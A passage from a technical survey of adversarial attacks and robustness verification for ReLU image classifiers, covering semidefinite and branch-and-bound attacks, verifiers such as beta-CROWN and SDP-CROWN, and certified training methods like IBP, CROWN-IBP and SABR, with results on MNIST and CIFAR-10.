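Here $a_i$ is the inner product of $u_i$ with $u_0$, the vector $r_i$ is the part of $u_i$ at right angles to $u_0$, and $\zeta$ is a random Gaussian vector shared by all the inputs. The expected score of $\hat z$ equals the program's maximum, but some entries of $\hat z$ may exceed $\delta$. With $n$ inputs, they exceed it by at most a factor of order $\sqrt{\log n}$ with high probability. For quadratic classifiers, the algorithm therefore either finds an adversarial example within about $\sqrt{\log n}$ times the allowed radius or proves that there is none within the allowed radius.

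The same method applies to a network with one hidden layer. A ReLU with input $t$ outputs $(t+|t|)/2$, and $|t|$ is the largest value of $yt$ for $y$ between −1 and 1. For hidden units whose output moves the network towards a mistake, the attacker can maximise over $y$ and the perturbation together, which again gives products of two unknowns. Units with the opposite effect contribute $-|t|$, which a convex solver can handle directly. The $\sqrt{\log n}$ guarantee does not extend to networks in general, so experiments are needed to show how well the attack works on them.

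Awasthi and colleagues tested the new attack on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, trained with PGD at $\delta=0.3$. They shrank the radius inside the program to 7% of 0.3 so that the final perturbations would stay within the threat set. The attack succeeded on 244 (30.5%) of 800 randomly chosen images where PGD had failed, and on 297 of 300 where PGD had succeeded. In a second test at $\delta=0.01$, it succeeded on all 138 images where PGD had succeeded. From the remaining images, they took the 100 on which the network's top two scores were closest, and the attack succeeded on 45 of them.

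These counts understate what the attack could do, because each run targeted only the wrong class with the second-highest score. Solving one program took about 200 seconds on a desktop computer. The successful perturbations often looked sparser than PGD's, which suggests the two attacks searched different parts of the ball.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues' interval attack broke about 28% of the images that had survived PGD on their PGD-trained MNIST network with two fully connected layers of 512 units, and about 5% of those on the convolutional network from the MNIST contest. Two quite different attacks therefore broke nearly a third of the images that survived PGD on fully connected MNIST networks, but there is no sign of so high a rate on the convolutional one. Both attacks use the network's weights, so neither result bears on the universality claim. A better-tuned PGD attack or Square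 Attack might also have found many of the same examples.

### Networks on which gradient steps suffice

At the other extreme are networks with random weights, where gradient attacks provably work. Take a wide two-layer ReLU network with $d$ inputs and $m$ hidden units. Draw each hidden unit's weights from a Gaussian with variance $1/d$, and set the output weights to $\pm1/\sqrt m$ at random. For an input of length $\lVert x\rVert$, the output is typically about $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt{2d}$ in size, and the gradient has a length of about $1/\sqrt2$. If the network were linear near $x$, the step needed to change the output's sign would be roughly

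$$\frac{\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt{2d}}{1/\sqrt2}=\frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\sqrt d}$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, this is about 1.8% of the length of the image vector. Bubeck and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for a broad range of random two-layer networks, a single gradient step of about this relative size changes the network's answer with high probability. The same year, Bartlett and colleagues extended the result to deeper random ReLU networks whose layers do not differ too much in width. Both results hold because a random network is almost linear over such short distances.

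Deng and colleagues went further for PGD on a random two-layer network with a smooth version of the ReLU. Their main theorem guarantees only that PGD finds a local maximum of the loss. But they also showed that a small enough Euclidean ball has only one local maximum on its surface, so PGD finds the true inner maximum with high probability.

These theorems describe a network before training. Deng and colleagues' proof assumes that the network's error stays above some fixed value throughout the ball. As training reduces the error, the gradient of their squared-error loss also shrinks, and the weights stop resembling random draws. They also tested a convolutional MNIST network by starting PGD near the points of lowest loss, where an attack makes the slowest progress. PGD escaped easily after a few epochs of adversarial training, but with much more difficulty after many.

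The single-step theorems also cannot establish that PGD is reliable on a robust network. They show that a short gradient step changes a random network's answer. If PGD training has worked, such a step does not change the trained network's answer for most images, so the theorems do not describe that network. They do help to explain why PGD gives useful training examples at the start of training.

### From worst cases to trained networks

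The hardness proofs use networks built to encode logical formulas, and nothing suggests that training on photographs produces such networks. The proofs also concern how running time grows across an infinite family of networks, so they don't establish how hard it is to find the worst perturbation for one particular network with 784 inputs.

Marro and Lombardi tested attacks on small trained networks by comparing the nearest adversarial example found by any of seven simple attacks, including PGD, with the nearest one that an exact solver could find. They did this for more than 2,200 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they used three architectures, with between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, and trained each one in three ways: normally, with PGD, and with PGD plus pruning and a penalty that makes verification easier.

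The pool's distances were on average 4.1% too long on MNIST and 2.2% too long on CIFAR-10. The error was smaller than one step of an 8-bit pixel value for 80% of MNIST images and 98% of CIFAR-10 images. The pool's distance also closely predicted the exact distance. These averages leave out the 12% of MNIST examples and 16% of CIFAR-10 examples for which the solver did not finish, and attacks may do worst on those examples.

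Attacks typically come within a few per cent of the optimum on networks for which no efficient algorithm has a comparable guarantee. Carlini and colleagues' ℓ1 results are consistent with this. The true minimum was on average 6.3% below the distance the attack found, a far smaller gap than the factor of $\ln n$ in Weng and colleagues' theorem. This is good evidence that small trained networks are much easier than the worst case. It is weaker evidence about accuracy at a fixed radius, where PGD's estimate was off by at least 10 percentage points on an MNIST network trained with a similar penalty.

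### Whether hardness protects the defender

NP-hardness does not guarantee that attackers will fail to find the adversarial examples that exist, so a defender cannot rely on it for safety in practice. It means that no efficient algorithm works on every network, but an attacker only needs one that works on the network they are attacking. Cryptographers need a much stronger property, which is that randomly generated keys are hard to break almost every time. Nobody has shown that PGD training produces networks with a similar property.

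Even if adversarial examples were computationally hard to find, someone could build a network from a formula whose solution they had chosen in advance, and so know an adversarial example that others could not find in any reasonable time. Hardness would also prevent honest defenders from confirming that their own network is robust. It would not affect the strongest claim for PGD training, which is about whether adversarial examples exist in the threat set, however hard they are to find.

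A defender can design a classifier so that attacking it is computationally hard. According to Marro and Lombardi, Garg and colleagues showed in 2020 that a classifier can resist attackers with limited computing power if every valid input must carry a cryptographic signature, because these attackers can alter the input but cannot forge a matching signature. This works only where a trusted source signs the data, and photographs are rarely signed this way.

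Marro and Lombardi's defence, Counter-Attack, runs an exact attack on each input the classifier receives and flags the input if the attack succeeds within $\varepsilon$. If an attacker changes $x$ into a misclassified $x'$ at most $\varepsilon$ away, the defender's attack on $x'$ succeeds because $x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x'$ and has a different label, so the system flags $x'$. To evade detection, an attacker who is allowed a larger radius has to find a misclassified point that is itself robust. This problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, which makes it harder in the worst case than running the defence.

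The defender must solve an NP-hard problem for every input, and the system also flags unaltered images that lie within $\varepsilon$ of a decision boundary. Using PGD instead of an exact solver saves time but removes the guarantee, because PGD may miss the point that would have exposed the attack.

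## Certified bounds on PGD-trained networks too large to solve exactly

Complete verifiers often run out of time on networks with more than a few thousand ReLUs. They then give only a lower bound on true robust accuracy, which for PGD-trained networks can be tens of percentage points below accuracy under attack. This gap has narrowed since 2020, mostly because of better verifiers but also because of better attacks.

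### How a relaxation loses precision

The triangle relaxation replaces an unstable ReLU with three linear conditions. If the unit's input $z$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, its output $y$ must satisfy

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

The error is largest at $z=0$, where it equals $u|l|/(u+|l|)$, so a wider input range means a larger error. In the earlier example, where the input lies between −1 and 1 and the upper limit is $(z+1)/2$, the largest error is 0.5.

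Errors in one layer widen the ranges in the next. Suppose a second-layer unit adds ten first-layer outputs and subtracts ten others, and its true input always lies between −1 and 1. If the relaxation can overstate each first-layer output by 0.5, the computed range can widen to [−6, 6]. The largest error in the second-layer unit's output then rises from 0.5 to 3, and that error carries into the third layer. Wide ranges also make stable units look unstable, which adds unnecessary triangles.

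A linear-programming solver can find the worst case that the triangles allow, but bound propagation is much faster. CROWN, the best-known method of this kind, bounds each unstable ReLU with one line above and one below, then works backwards from the output to the pixels. This gives a linear function of the pixels that is a lower bound on the margin, the correct class's logit minus a rival's. Minimising this function over an ℓ∞ ball only requires moving each pixel to whichever end of its range lowers the function. If the minimum is positive for every rival class, the image is robust.

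### Splitting unstable ReLUs

Branch and bound removes the relaxation's errors a few at a time. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that several earlier complete verifiers are special cases of it. For robustness, the procedure is:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin. If it is positive, stop, because the image is robust.
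2. Otherwise, choose an unstable ReLU and split the problem into two cases, one with its input at or above zero and one with it below.
3. Bound each case separately. Discard any case with a positive bound and split the others again.
4. Stop when no cases are left, or when one of them yields an adversarial example.

In an invented example, two hidden units both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for the same $z$ between −1 and 1. Call their outputs $a$ and $b$, and let the margin be $0.3+a-b$. The outputs always cancel, so the true margin is 0.3. The relaxation treats the units separately and allows $a=0$ and $b=0.5$ at $z=0$, which gives a margin of −0.2 and leaves the image undecided. One split, into $z\ge 0$ and $z<0$, proves that the margin is 0.3, because both units output $z$ in the first case and 0 in the second.

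This only works if the verifier uses the split when it bounds the other unit, and plain bound propagation cannot. For the case $z\ge 0$, it would set $a=z$ but still let $z$ fall to −1, and the bound would drop to −0.7. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, whose lead author had also led the work on the interval attack, fixed this by subtracting $\beta z$ from the margin, with $\beta\ge 0$. Since $z$ is not negative in this case, the subtraction can only lower the margin, so the result is still a valid lower bound:

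$$0.3+z-\frac{z+1}{2}-\beta z=-0.2+(0.5-\beta)z$$

Setting $\beta=0.5$ raises the bound back to −0.2. Recomputing the second unit's input range under the split then gives 0 to 1, so $b=z$ and the bound rises to 0.3. In a real network, β-CROWN tunes thousands of these multipliers by gradient ascent. Every non-negative choice gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time.

A verifier can split far more often when each bound takes little compute. On 100 problems for a small CIFAR-10 network, an older linear-programming method averaged about 1,000 branches and 2,368 seconds per problem, and it reached the one-hour limit on 36% of them. β-CROWN averaged about 208,000 branches in 118 seconds and reached the limit on 3%. α,β-CROWN, the verifier built on it, won VNN-COMP 2021, the annual competition for neural-network verifiers.

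### Semidefinite bounds

A semidefinite relaxation starts from an exact description of the ReLU:

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y(y-z)=0$$

The last condition forces $y$ to equal either 0 or $z$, but it contains products of unknowns, so the problem is not convex. As in Awasthi and colleagues' attack, the relaxation replaces each product with a separate unknown and requires the matrix of these unknowns to be positive semidefinite. For a single ReLU with an input between −1 and 1, this is no improvement at $z=0$, where the relaxation still allows $y=0.5$. Its advantage comes from the matrix entries for pairs of different units, which limit how their errors can combine.

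A standard semidefinite programming solver's memory use grows with the fourth power of the number of units, so a network with 10,000 units would need about 10 petabytes. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that avoids storing the matrix. It works with the dual problem, in which any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, and computes each step with a few forward and backward passes through the network. Memory use then grows only in proportion to the number of units, but one problem on a convolutional network could still take three hours on a GPU.

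The tested networks were not trained to be easy to verify. The table gives results for one convolutional architecture with about 10,000 hidden units. Radii are on the 0-to-1 scale for MNIST and the 0-to-255 scale for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and training | Test ε | Unaltered images | Under PGD | Certified, semidefinite | Certified, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD at 0.3 | 0.3 | 98.6% | 80.0% | 43.4% | 0.2% |
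| CIFAR-10, PGD at 2.2 | 2 | 68.7% | 53.8% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD at 4.4 | 2 | 56.4% | 49.4% | 40.0% | 38.9% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD at 8.8 | 8 | 46.9% | 30.6% | 18.0% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD at 8.8 mixed with unaltered images | 8 | 56.7% | 26.4% | 9.0% | 0.1% |

Dathathri and colleagues say they used only 100 images for the semidefinite figures, although 43.4% of 100 is not a whole number of images. A sample of 100 would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, far too small to explain the 36.6-point gap on MNIST.

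The two CIFAR-10 networks tested at ε = 2 suggest that certified accuracy can be a poor measure of robustness. Training at ε = 4.4 instead of 2.2 raised the accuracy proved by the linear certificate from 5.8% to 38.9%, while accuracy under PGD fell from 53.8% to 49.4%. The network trained at 4.4 was much easier to certify but probably no more robust.

### The same networks under β-CROWN

Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN on seven of these networks, using 200 test images for each. On the MNIST network at ε = 0.3, certified accuracy rose from 43.4% to 70.5%, while accuracy under 200-step PGD was 76.5%. Most of the original gap between certified and PGD accuracy had therefore come from a loose certificate. The PGD figure was also 3.5 points lower than before, but the two teams used different samples and perhaps different attack settings. β-CROWN took an average of 21 seconds per image, compared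 with more than 20 hours for the semidefinite method.

The CIFAR-10 tests used only ε = 2. For the network trained at ε = 2.2, certified accuracy rose from 39.6% to 44.0%, compared with 50.0% accuracy under PGD. For a larger network with 20,000 hidden units, certified accuracy rose from 32.8% to 46.5%, but accuracy under PGD was 65.0%, leaving 18.5 points unresolved. The comparison did not include the networks tested at ε = 8, the usual radius on CIFAR-10.

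Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that the original linear-programming figures were unnecessarily low. Plain CROWN certified 35.5% on the CIFAR-10 network for which Dathathri and colleagues' linear program had certified 5.8%, and it took under a second per image. A linear program should do at least as well as CROWN if both start from the same ranges for the hidden units, so the linear program probably started from wider ones. The ranges also affect the semidefinite method. On a fully connected MNIST network at ε = 0.1, computing them with CROWN instead of simple interval arithmetic raised the method's certified accuracy from 83.0% to 91.2%. The network's accuracy under PGD was 93.4%.

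### BaB-Attack and the undecided images

A better certificate can only show that the lower figure is too low. To check whether the upper figure was too high, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, turned branch and bound into an attack. They first collected the images that α,β-CROWN had failed to prove robust and that had withstood AutoAttack and two versions of PGD. Both versions targeted every wrong class, with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts each.

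BaB-Attack searches over patterns of active and inactive ReLUs instead of over pixels. Like Croce and Hein's search over linear regions, it can solve any one pattern exactly but cannot try them all, so it runs two searches in parallel:

- **From the top down.** It splits eight ReLUs at a time, which turns each case into 256, and bounds all the new cases together on a GPU. It discards any case with a positive bound and tends to keep those with the most negative ones. It then passes the promising cases to a mixed-integer solver, after also fixing the ReLUs whose states agree across a pool of near misses from PGD and other searches.
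- **From the bottom up.** It takes one near miss and keeps most of its ReLU pattern, but frees the ReLUs on which the near misses disagree. The solver then looks for the best way to set those.

The verifiers behind the first search normally expand the case with the worst bound, which gives a wide, shallow tree. That suits a proof, which has to eliminate every case, but an adversarial example corresponds to a single complete pattern at the bottom of the tree.

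The table covers all 10,000 test images for seven networks, labelled with the letters Zhang and colleagues use. The last column, calculated from their counts, gives a range for the share of images on which each network is robust. The lower end is the share proved robust, and the upper end adds the images still undecided after BaB-Attack.

| Network | ε | Correct, unaltered | Broken by earlier attacks | Proved robust | Undecided | Broken by BaB-Attack | True robust accuracy |
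|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: MNIST, PGD-trained, small | 0.3 | 9,794 | 1,576 | 8,171 | 47 | 20 | 81.71–81.98% |
| B: MNIST, PGD-trained, larger | 0.3 | 9,633 | 2,271 | 6,746 | 616 | 32 | 67.46–73.30% |
| C: CIFAR-10, PGD-trained | 2 | 6,563 | 1,664 | 4,748 | 151 | 3 | 47.48–48.96% |
| D: CIFAR-10, PGD-trained | 2 | 6,873 | 1,643 | 4,965 | 265 | 1 | 49.65–52.29% |
| E: CIFAR-10, PGD mixed with unaltered images | 2 | 7,418 | 2,069 | 4,435 | 914 | 6 | 44.35–53.43% |
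| G: CIFAR-10, relaxation-trained | 2 | 6,086 | 1,071 | 5,015 | 0 | – | 50.15% |
| H: CIFAR-10, relaxation-trained, large | 8 | 2,707 | 463 | 2,243 | 1 | – | 22.43–22.44% |

Networks D and E match two of Dathathri and colleagues' networks in accuracy on unaltered images. The table omits network F, which had ordinary training. BaB-Attack succeeded on 26 of that network's 1,207 undecided images.

On networks A to E, BaB-Attack succeeded on 62 of 1,993 undecided images, or 3.1%. PGD had failed on these 62 images even with a million steps per target class, but the new successes lowered accuracy under attack by only 0.01 to 0.32 percentage points.

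Network A gives the clearest measure of how much the earlier attacks missed, because so few of its images remain undecided. Those attacks had broken 1,576 images, and between 20 and 47 more were vulnerable, so they missed between 1.3% and 2.9% of the vulnerable images that the network classified correctly when unperturbed. A single PGD attack did much worse in the exact-verification studies, often missing more than a tenth of such images. The earlier attacks missed none on network G and at most one on network H, a relaxation-trained network that Tjeng and colleagues had also used.

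The results for the other networks are less certain. On B, the attacks missed at least 32 vulnerable images and could have missed all 616 undecided ones. BaB-Attack's low success rate suggests that most of the 616 are robust, but it stopped after an hour per image and searched only a tiny part of the possible patterns. The undecided images are also an unusual group, selected because both attacks and proofs had failed on them. Zhang and colleagues found that, on images BaB-Attack could not break, it still usually came closer to causing a misclassification than the earlier attacks had. The earlier attacks had therefore not reached the inner maximum on most of these images either, even though BaB-Attack also failed to break them.

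The undecided images were also hard to break with six further attacks that search over pixels. Square Attack, with more queries and restarts than usual, broke four of them on A and three on B. A version of AutoAttack that uses more compute broke two on A. None of the six attacks broke any on C, D or E.

On B, BaB-Attack's top-down search guided by bounds broke six images on its own, or ten when it also fixed the ReLUs on which the near misses agreed. Adding the bottom-up search instead raised the count from six to 31, so most of the successes depended on starting from a near miss and changing the states of some ReLUs. Restarting PGD from the same near misses did not help. PGD had apparently come close to these adversarial examples but stopped at a local maximum.

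### Why PGD training makes proofs hard

PGD training doesn't directly train a network to be easy to analyse. Tjeng and colleagues counted 546 unstable ReLUs per image after PGD training, which allow up to $2^{546}$ activation patterns, or about $10^{164}$. After training on a relaxation they counted 121, which allow up to about $10^{36}$. Verifiers avoid trying every pattern by using bounds to eliminate some early, but each unstable ReLU adds error to those bounds through its triangle relaxation.

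Training at a larger radius than the test radius probably helps for the same reason. A network trained to withstand changes of 4.4 should have fewer ReLUs that switch within a ball of radius 2. Dathathri and colleagues did not count these ReLUs but found that such training made verification easier for every verifier they tried. Mixing unaltered images into training raised accuracy on such images but made certification harder.

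Networks D and G have the same layers and were tested at the same radius, so comparing them shows how the difficulty of verification affects what can be certified. G was trained on a relaxation and is easy to verify, and its true robust accuracy is exactly 50.15%. D was trained with PGD. It classifies 7.9 points more of the unaltered images correctly, and its true robust accuracy is between 49.65% and 52.29%. D is therefore at worst half a point less robust than G and may be two points more robust, but the verifier failed to resolve 265 of D's images and none of G's. Someone comparing the two networks with the loose linear bounds of 2020 would have concluded that PGD training had produced almost no robustness.

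### Euclidean balls

Bound propagation is much looser for ℓ2 threat sets. CROWN and its successors build their ReLU bounds over a box, so they replace a Euclidean ball with the smallest box that contains it. With $n$ inputs, the corners of that box are $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, or about 28 times for an MNIST image and 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image.

In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used semidefinite programming to derive linear bounds that hold on the ball itself. The method adds only one parameter per layer, so it is nearly as fast as ordinary bound propagation. They proved that, for a single layer of ReLUs and a ball centred at zero, the new bounds can be up to $\sqrt n$ times tighter. The table gives certified accuracy on 200 images. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS extend β-CROWN with cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that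 remove parts of the relaxation the network can never reach.

| Network | ℓ2 radius | Under PGD | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 54% | 36% | 41% | 38% | 32.5% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.3 | 84.5% | 16% | 19.5% | 17% | 81.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 20,000-unit architecture | 24/255 | 59.5% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 65,000 units | 8/255 | 72.5% | 5% | 6% | 6% | 63.5% |

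Three strong verifiers left a gap of more than 56 points on the third network, and a different relaxation removed over 80% of it. A full semidefinite program did even better on the fully connected network, where it certified 53% of images and took about 20 minutes per image, but it was too slow for the other networks.

These results are weak evidence about PGD training itself, because Chiu and colleagues retrained every network to have a small Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast its outputs can change as the input moves. A small constant makes robustness easier to prove. On the largest network, just multiplying the layers' limits certified 47.5%, far more than β-CROWN did. The cutting-plane figures also apply only to Euclidean balls, and both methods may improve on β-CROWN's 2021 results for ℓ∞ balls.

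### Network size and the benchmark leaders

Larger networks are harder to certify, but size isn't the only factor. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, β-CROWN left 6% of images undecided on the 10,000-unit network trained at ε = 2.2 and 18.5% on the 20,000-unit one. In preliminary tests by Dathathri and colleagues, the undecided share for their semidefinite method grew further on larger networks. Yet on MNIST, β-CROWN left 20% undecided on a fully connected network with eight layers of 100 units and only 1.1% on a much larger convolutional one, although the test radii may have differed. A verifier can also settle nearly every image on a large network if the network was trained to be verifiable, as Network H was.

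The networks that rank highest on attack benchmarks are far larger than any PGD-trained network above, and they were not trained to be easy to verify. Wang and colleagues write that branch-and-bound verifiers are far from scaling to ImageNet models. BaB-Attack has the same limit because it uses the verifier's bounds to guide its search.

These methods therefore provide neither a useful lower bound nor a search over ReLU patterns for RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leader, which scores 73.71% under AutoAttack at ε = 8. On the small PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks C and D, proofs show that strong attacks at ε = 2 overestimated robust accuracy by at most 1.5 and 2.7 points, respectively. It would be reasonable to guess that the error on the leader is similar, but that extrapolates from ε = 2 to ε = 8 and from thousands of ReLUs to a far larger network. Even on Dathathri and colleagues' 10,000-unit network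 at ε = 8, certified accuracy was 12.6 points below accuracy under attack.

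## Training on an upper bound of the worst-case loss

Better verifiers have closed only part of the gap between accuracy under attack and provable accuracy for PGD-trained networks. Another approach, certified training, aims to produce networks that are easier to verify. It replaces PGD's lower bound on the inner maximum with an upper bound, or with an estimate built from one. If training brings an upper bound down to some value, the inner maximum cannot exceed that value. A low loss under PGD gives no such guarantee, because the maximum may be higher than the loss PGD finds.

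### A training loss that is also a proof

An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound $\underline m_i$ on the margin between the correct class and each wrong class $i$, valid for every perturbation in the threat set. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, turned such bounds into a training loss by using them in place of the real margins. For cross-entropy this gives

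$$L_{\text{up}}=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\ne y}e^{-\underline m_i}\Big)$$

No allowed perturbation can raise the loss above $L_{\text{up}}$. If $L_{\text{up}}$ is below ln 2, the exponentials add up to less than 1, so every margin bound is positive and the image is certified. The proof covers only that image and the current weights, so a test image needs its own calculation.

Wong and Kolter's bounds come from the triangle relaxation. Solving its linear program for every image and wrong class at each training step would be far too slow. But any permitted solution of the program's dual problem gives a valid lower bound on the margin, so Wong and Kolter fix one such solution in advance. Computing the bound then takes a single backward pass through a version of the network in which each unstable ReLU, with input between $l$ and $u$, becomes a straight line of slope $u/(u-l)$:

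$$\text{margin}\;\ge\;m_{\text{lin}}(x)-\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1-\sum_{j}|l_j|\,\nu_j$$

Here $m_{\text{lin}}(x)$ is the margin of this straightened network on the original image, and $g$ is the gradient of that margin with respect to the pixels. The second term is therefore the most that an ℓ∞ perturbation can lower the margin. The last term accounts for the relaxation by summing over the unstable ReLUs, where $\nu_j$ is the rate at which raising unit $j$'s input lowers the margin, or zero if raising the input increases the margin. The ranges $l$ and $u$ come from applying the same calculation layer by layer, which is the slow part of computing the bound.

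On MNIST at ε = 0.1, an ordinary network misclassified 1.07% of unaltered test images and 81.68% under PGD, and the bound could not certify any of them as robust. Wong and Kolter's training on the bound gave an error of 1.80% on unaltered images and 4.11% under PGD, with a guarantee that no attack in the threat set could raise it above 5.82%. Much of the gap between 4.11% and 5.82% was probably due to looseness in the bound, since Tjeng and colleagues' exact solver found a true worst-case error of 4.38% for a relaxation-trained network with the same error under PGD. Wong and Kolter's training took about five hours on one GPU, between 100 and 1,000 times the computation of ordinary training.

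### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is much cheaper. It tracks only the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. In an invented example, an image has two pixels, $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=0.3$, and ε is 0.1. The network has two hidden units,

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1+0.1)$$

The correct class's logit is $2h_1$ and the wrong class's is $h_1+h_2$. IBP works forward from the pixels:

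1. The pixels lie in [0.4, 0.6] and [0.2, 0.4]. Each range has a centre, 0.5 or 0.3, and a radius of 0.1.
2. The first layer's weights act on the centres as usual, giving 0.7 and −0.1. The radii use the weights' absolute values, giving 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3 and 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The ReLU inputs therefore lie in [0.4, 1.0] and [−0.3, 0.1].
3. A ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both ends of each range is enough. This puts $h_1$ in [0.4, 1.0] and $h_2$ in [0, 0.1].
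4. The correct logit lies in [0.8, 2.0] and the wrong one in [0.4, 1.1].

Subtracting the highest wrong logit from the lowest correct one gives a lower bound of −0.3 on the margin, which doesn't show whether the image is robust. The bound is loose because it uses $h_1=0.4$ for one logit and $h_1=1.0$ for the other, and no single image can produce both. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the logits first and then bounding the difference. The margin is then $h_1-h_2$, which is at least 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so the image is robust and $L_{\text{up}}$ is 0.55. This bound is exact here, because setting both pixels to 0.4 gives a margin of 0.3.

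Interval bounds are usually looser than this. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is always 0, but when $x$ is between −1 and 1, each term lies in [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] because it treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on the same $x$. The triangle relaxation partly accounts for this dependence and gives [−0.5, 0.5].

IBP needs only about two forward passes through the network, so Gowal and colleagues could train large networks on it. Their loss combines the ordinary loss on the unaltered image with the upper bound:

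$$\kappa\,L(x)+(1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{up}}(x)$$

At the start of training, the intervals are so wide that the upper bound gives little guidance. Gowal and colleagues therefore begin with $\kappa=1$ and ε = 0, then slowly lower $\kappa$ to one half and raise ε to its target. They reduced the best proven error on MNIST at ε = 0.3 from 19.32% to 8.05%, and on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 from 78.22% to 67.96%. They also trained a classifier on ImageNet photographs scaled to 64 × 64, with a proven error of 93.87% at ε = 1/255, which is poor but better than the 99.9% error expected from guessing.

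These results are possible because training changes the network to suit the bound. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) bounded the error of an IBP-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3 in three ways. The upper bound was 10.68% with IBP, 65.26% with CROWN and 97.77% with Wong and Kolter's type of bound. On ordinary networks, the other two methods are usually much tighter than IBP, so a bound's tightness depends on the network.

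### Why looser bounds often train better

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) tested whether tighter bounds, which are closer to the true worst-case loss, are also better for training. It trained the same MNIST network with several bounds and measured certified accuracy at ε = 0.3. It scored each bound's tightness on an ordinary network by the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so a higher score means a tighter bound.

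| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Symbolic intervals | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| IBP for hidden layers, CROWN for the output | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Ranking the bounds by how many images training on them certifies almost exactly reverses their ranking by tightness. Jovanović and colleagues proved that if one bound is always at least as tight as another, the best weights for the looser bound certify at least as many images under the tighter one. With a perfect optimiser, training on the tighter bound therefore could not certify fewer images. Symbolic intervals are always at least as tight as IBP, yet the share of images certified was 3.1 percentage points lower when training used them. The problem must therefore lie in how gradient descent searches for the weights.

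Jovanović and colleagues propose two causes:

- **Jumps in the loss.** CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU from below with the line $y\ge 0$ if $|l|\ge u$, and with $y\ge z$ otherwise. Suppose $l=-1$. When $u$ is 0.99, the lowest output that the line allows is 0. When $u$ is 1.01, it is −1. A tiny change in the weights can thus cause a large change in the bound, and the gradient gives no warning of it. Symbolic intervals jump too, when a ReLU goes from stable to unstable.
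- **Sensitivity to the weights.** Some bounds depend on the weights in such a complicated way that the gradient is a poor guide even a short distance away. Wong and Kolter's bound has no jumps, so this is the likelier explanation for its result.

IBP has neither problem. Jovanović and colleagues also tried modifying the tighter bounds, but fixing one property often made another worse.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a different explanation: training on linear relaxations keeps the weights too small. They trained a small MNIST network with a bound like Wong and Kolter's while raising ε from 0 to 0.3. The size of the weights in one layer did not grow, and at about ε = 0.2 it began to shrink as the proven error rose. This result covers only one layer of one network, and poor optimisation could have caused the shrinking, so it does not rule out the first explanation.

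Later attempts to train with tight bounds, including work by Balauca and colleagues in 2024, have tried to smooth the loss. De Palma cites results showing that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions, which is a theoretical reason to keep trying. But *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a shared code library and benchmark for certified training, still describes intervals as the most effective choice. The leading methods for ReLU networks have kept IBP and changed what they combine it with.

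### Combining attacks with bounds

CROWN-IBP, Zhang and colleagues' method, uses IBP for the hidden layers and CROWN only for the output, which keeps the cost down. It then mixes the resulting margin bound with the plain IBP bound:

$$(1-\beta)\,\underline m_{\text{IBP}}+\beta\,\underline m_{\text{CROWN-IBP}}$$

The weight $\beta$ falls from 1 to 0 during training, so training uses a tighter bound early on, when plain interval bounds are loosest, and finishes with pure IBP. A mixture of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the loss computed from it is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

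*Certified Training* (2022) introduced SABR, which gives up this guarantee. SABR runs PGD, places a small box around the point that PGD finds, and applies IBP to that box only. The box has radius $\lambda\varepsilon$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and SABR shifts it if needed to keep it inside the threat set. The intervals start narrower, so they lose less precision on the way to the output, but the bound holds only inside the box. On an MNIST image, even a box with $\lambda=0.9$ fills only about $10^{-36}$ of the ball's volume, and an adversarial example could lie anywhere in the rest.

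TAPS splits the network instead of shrinking the ball. It uses IBP for the earlier layers and PGD for the later ones, so that IBP's overestimate and PGD's underestimate partly cancel. STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's small box.

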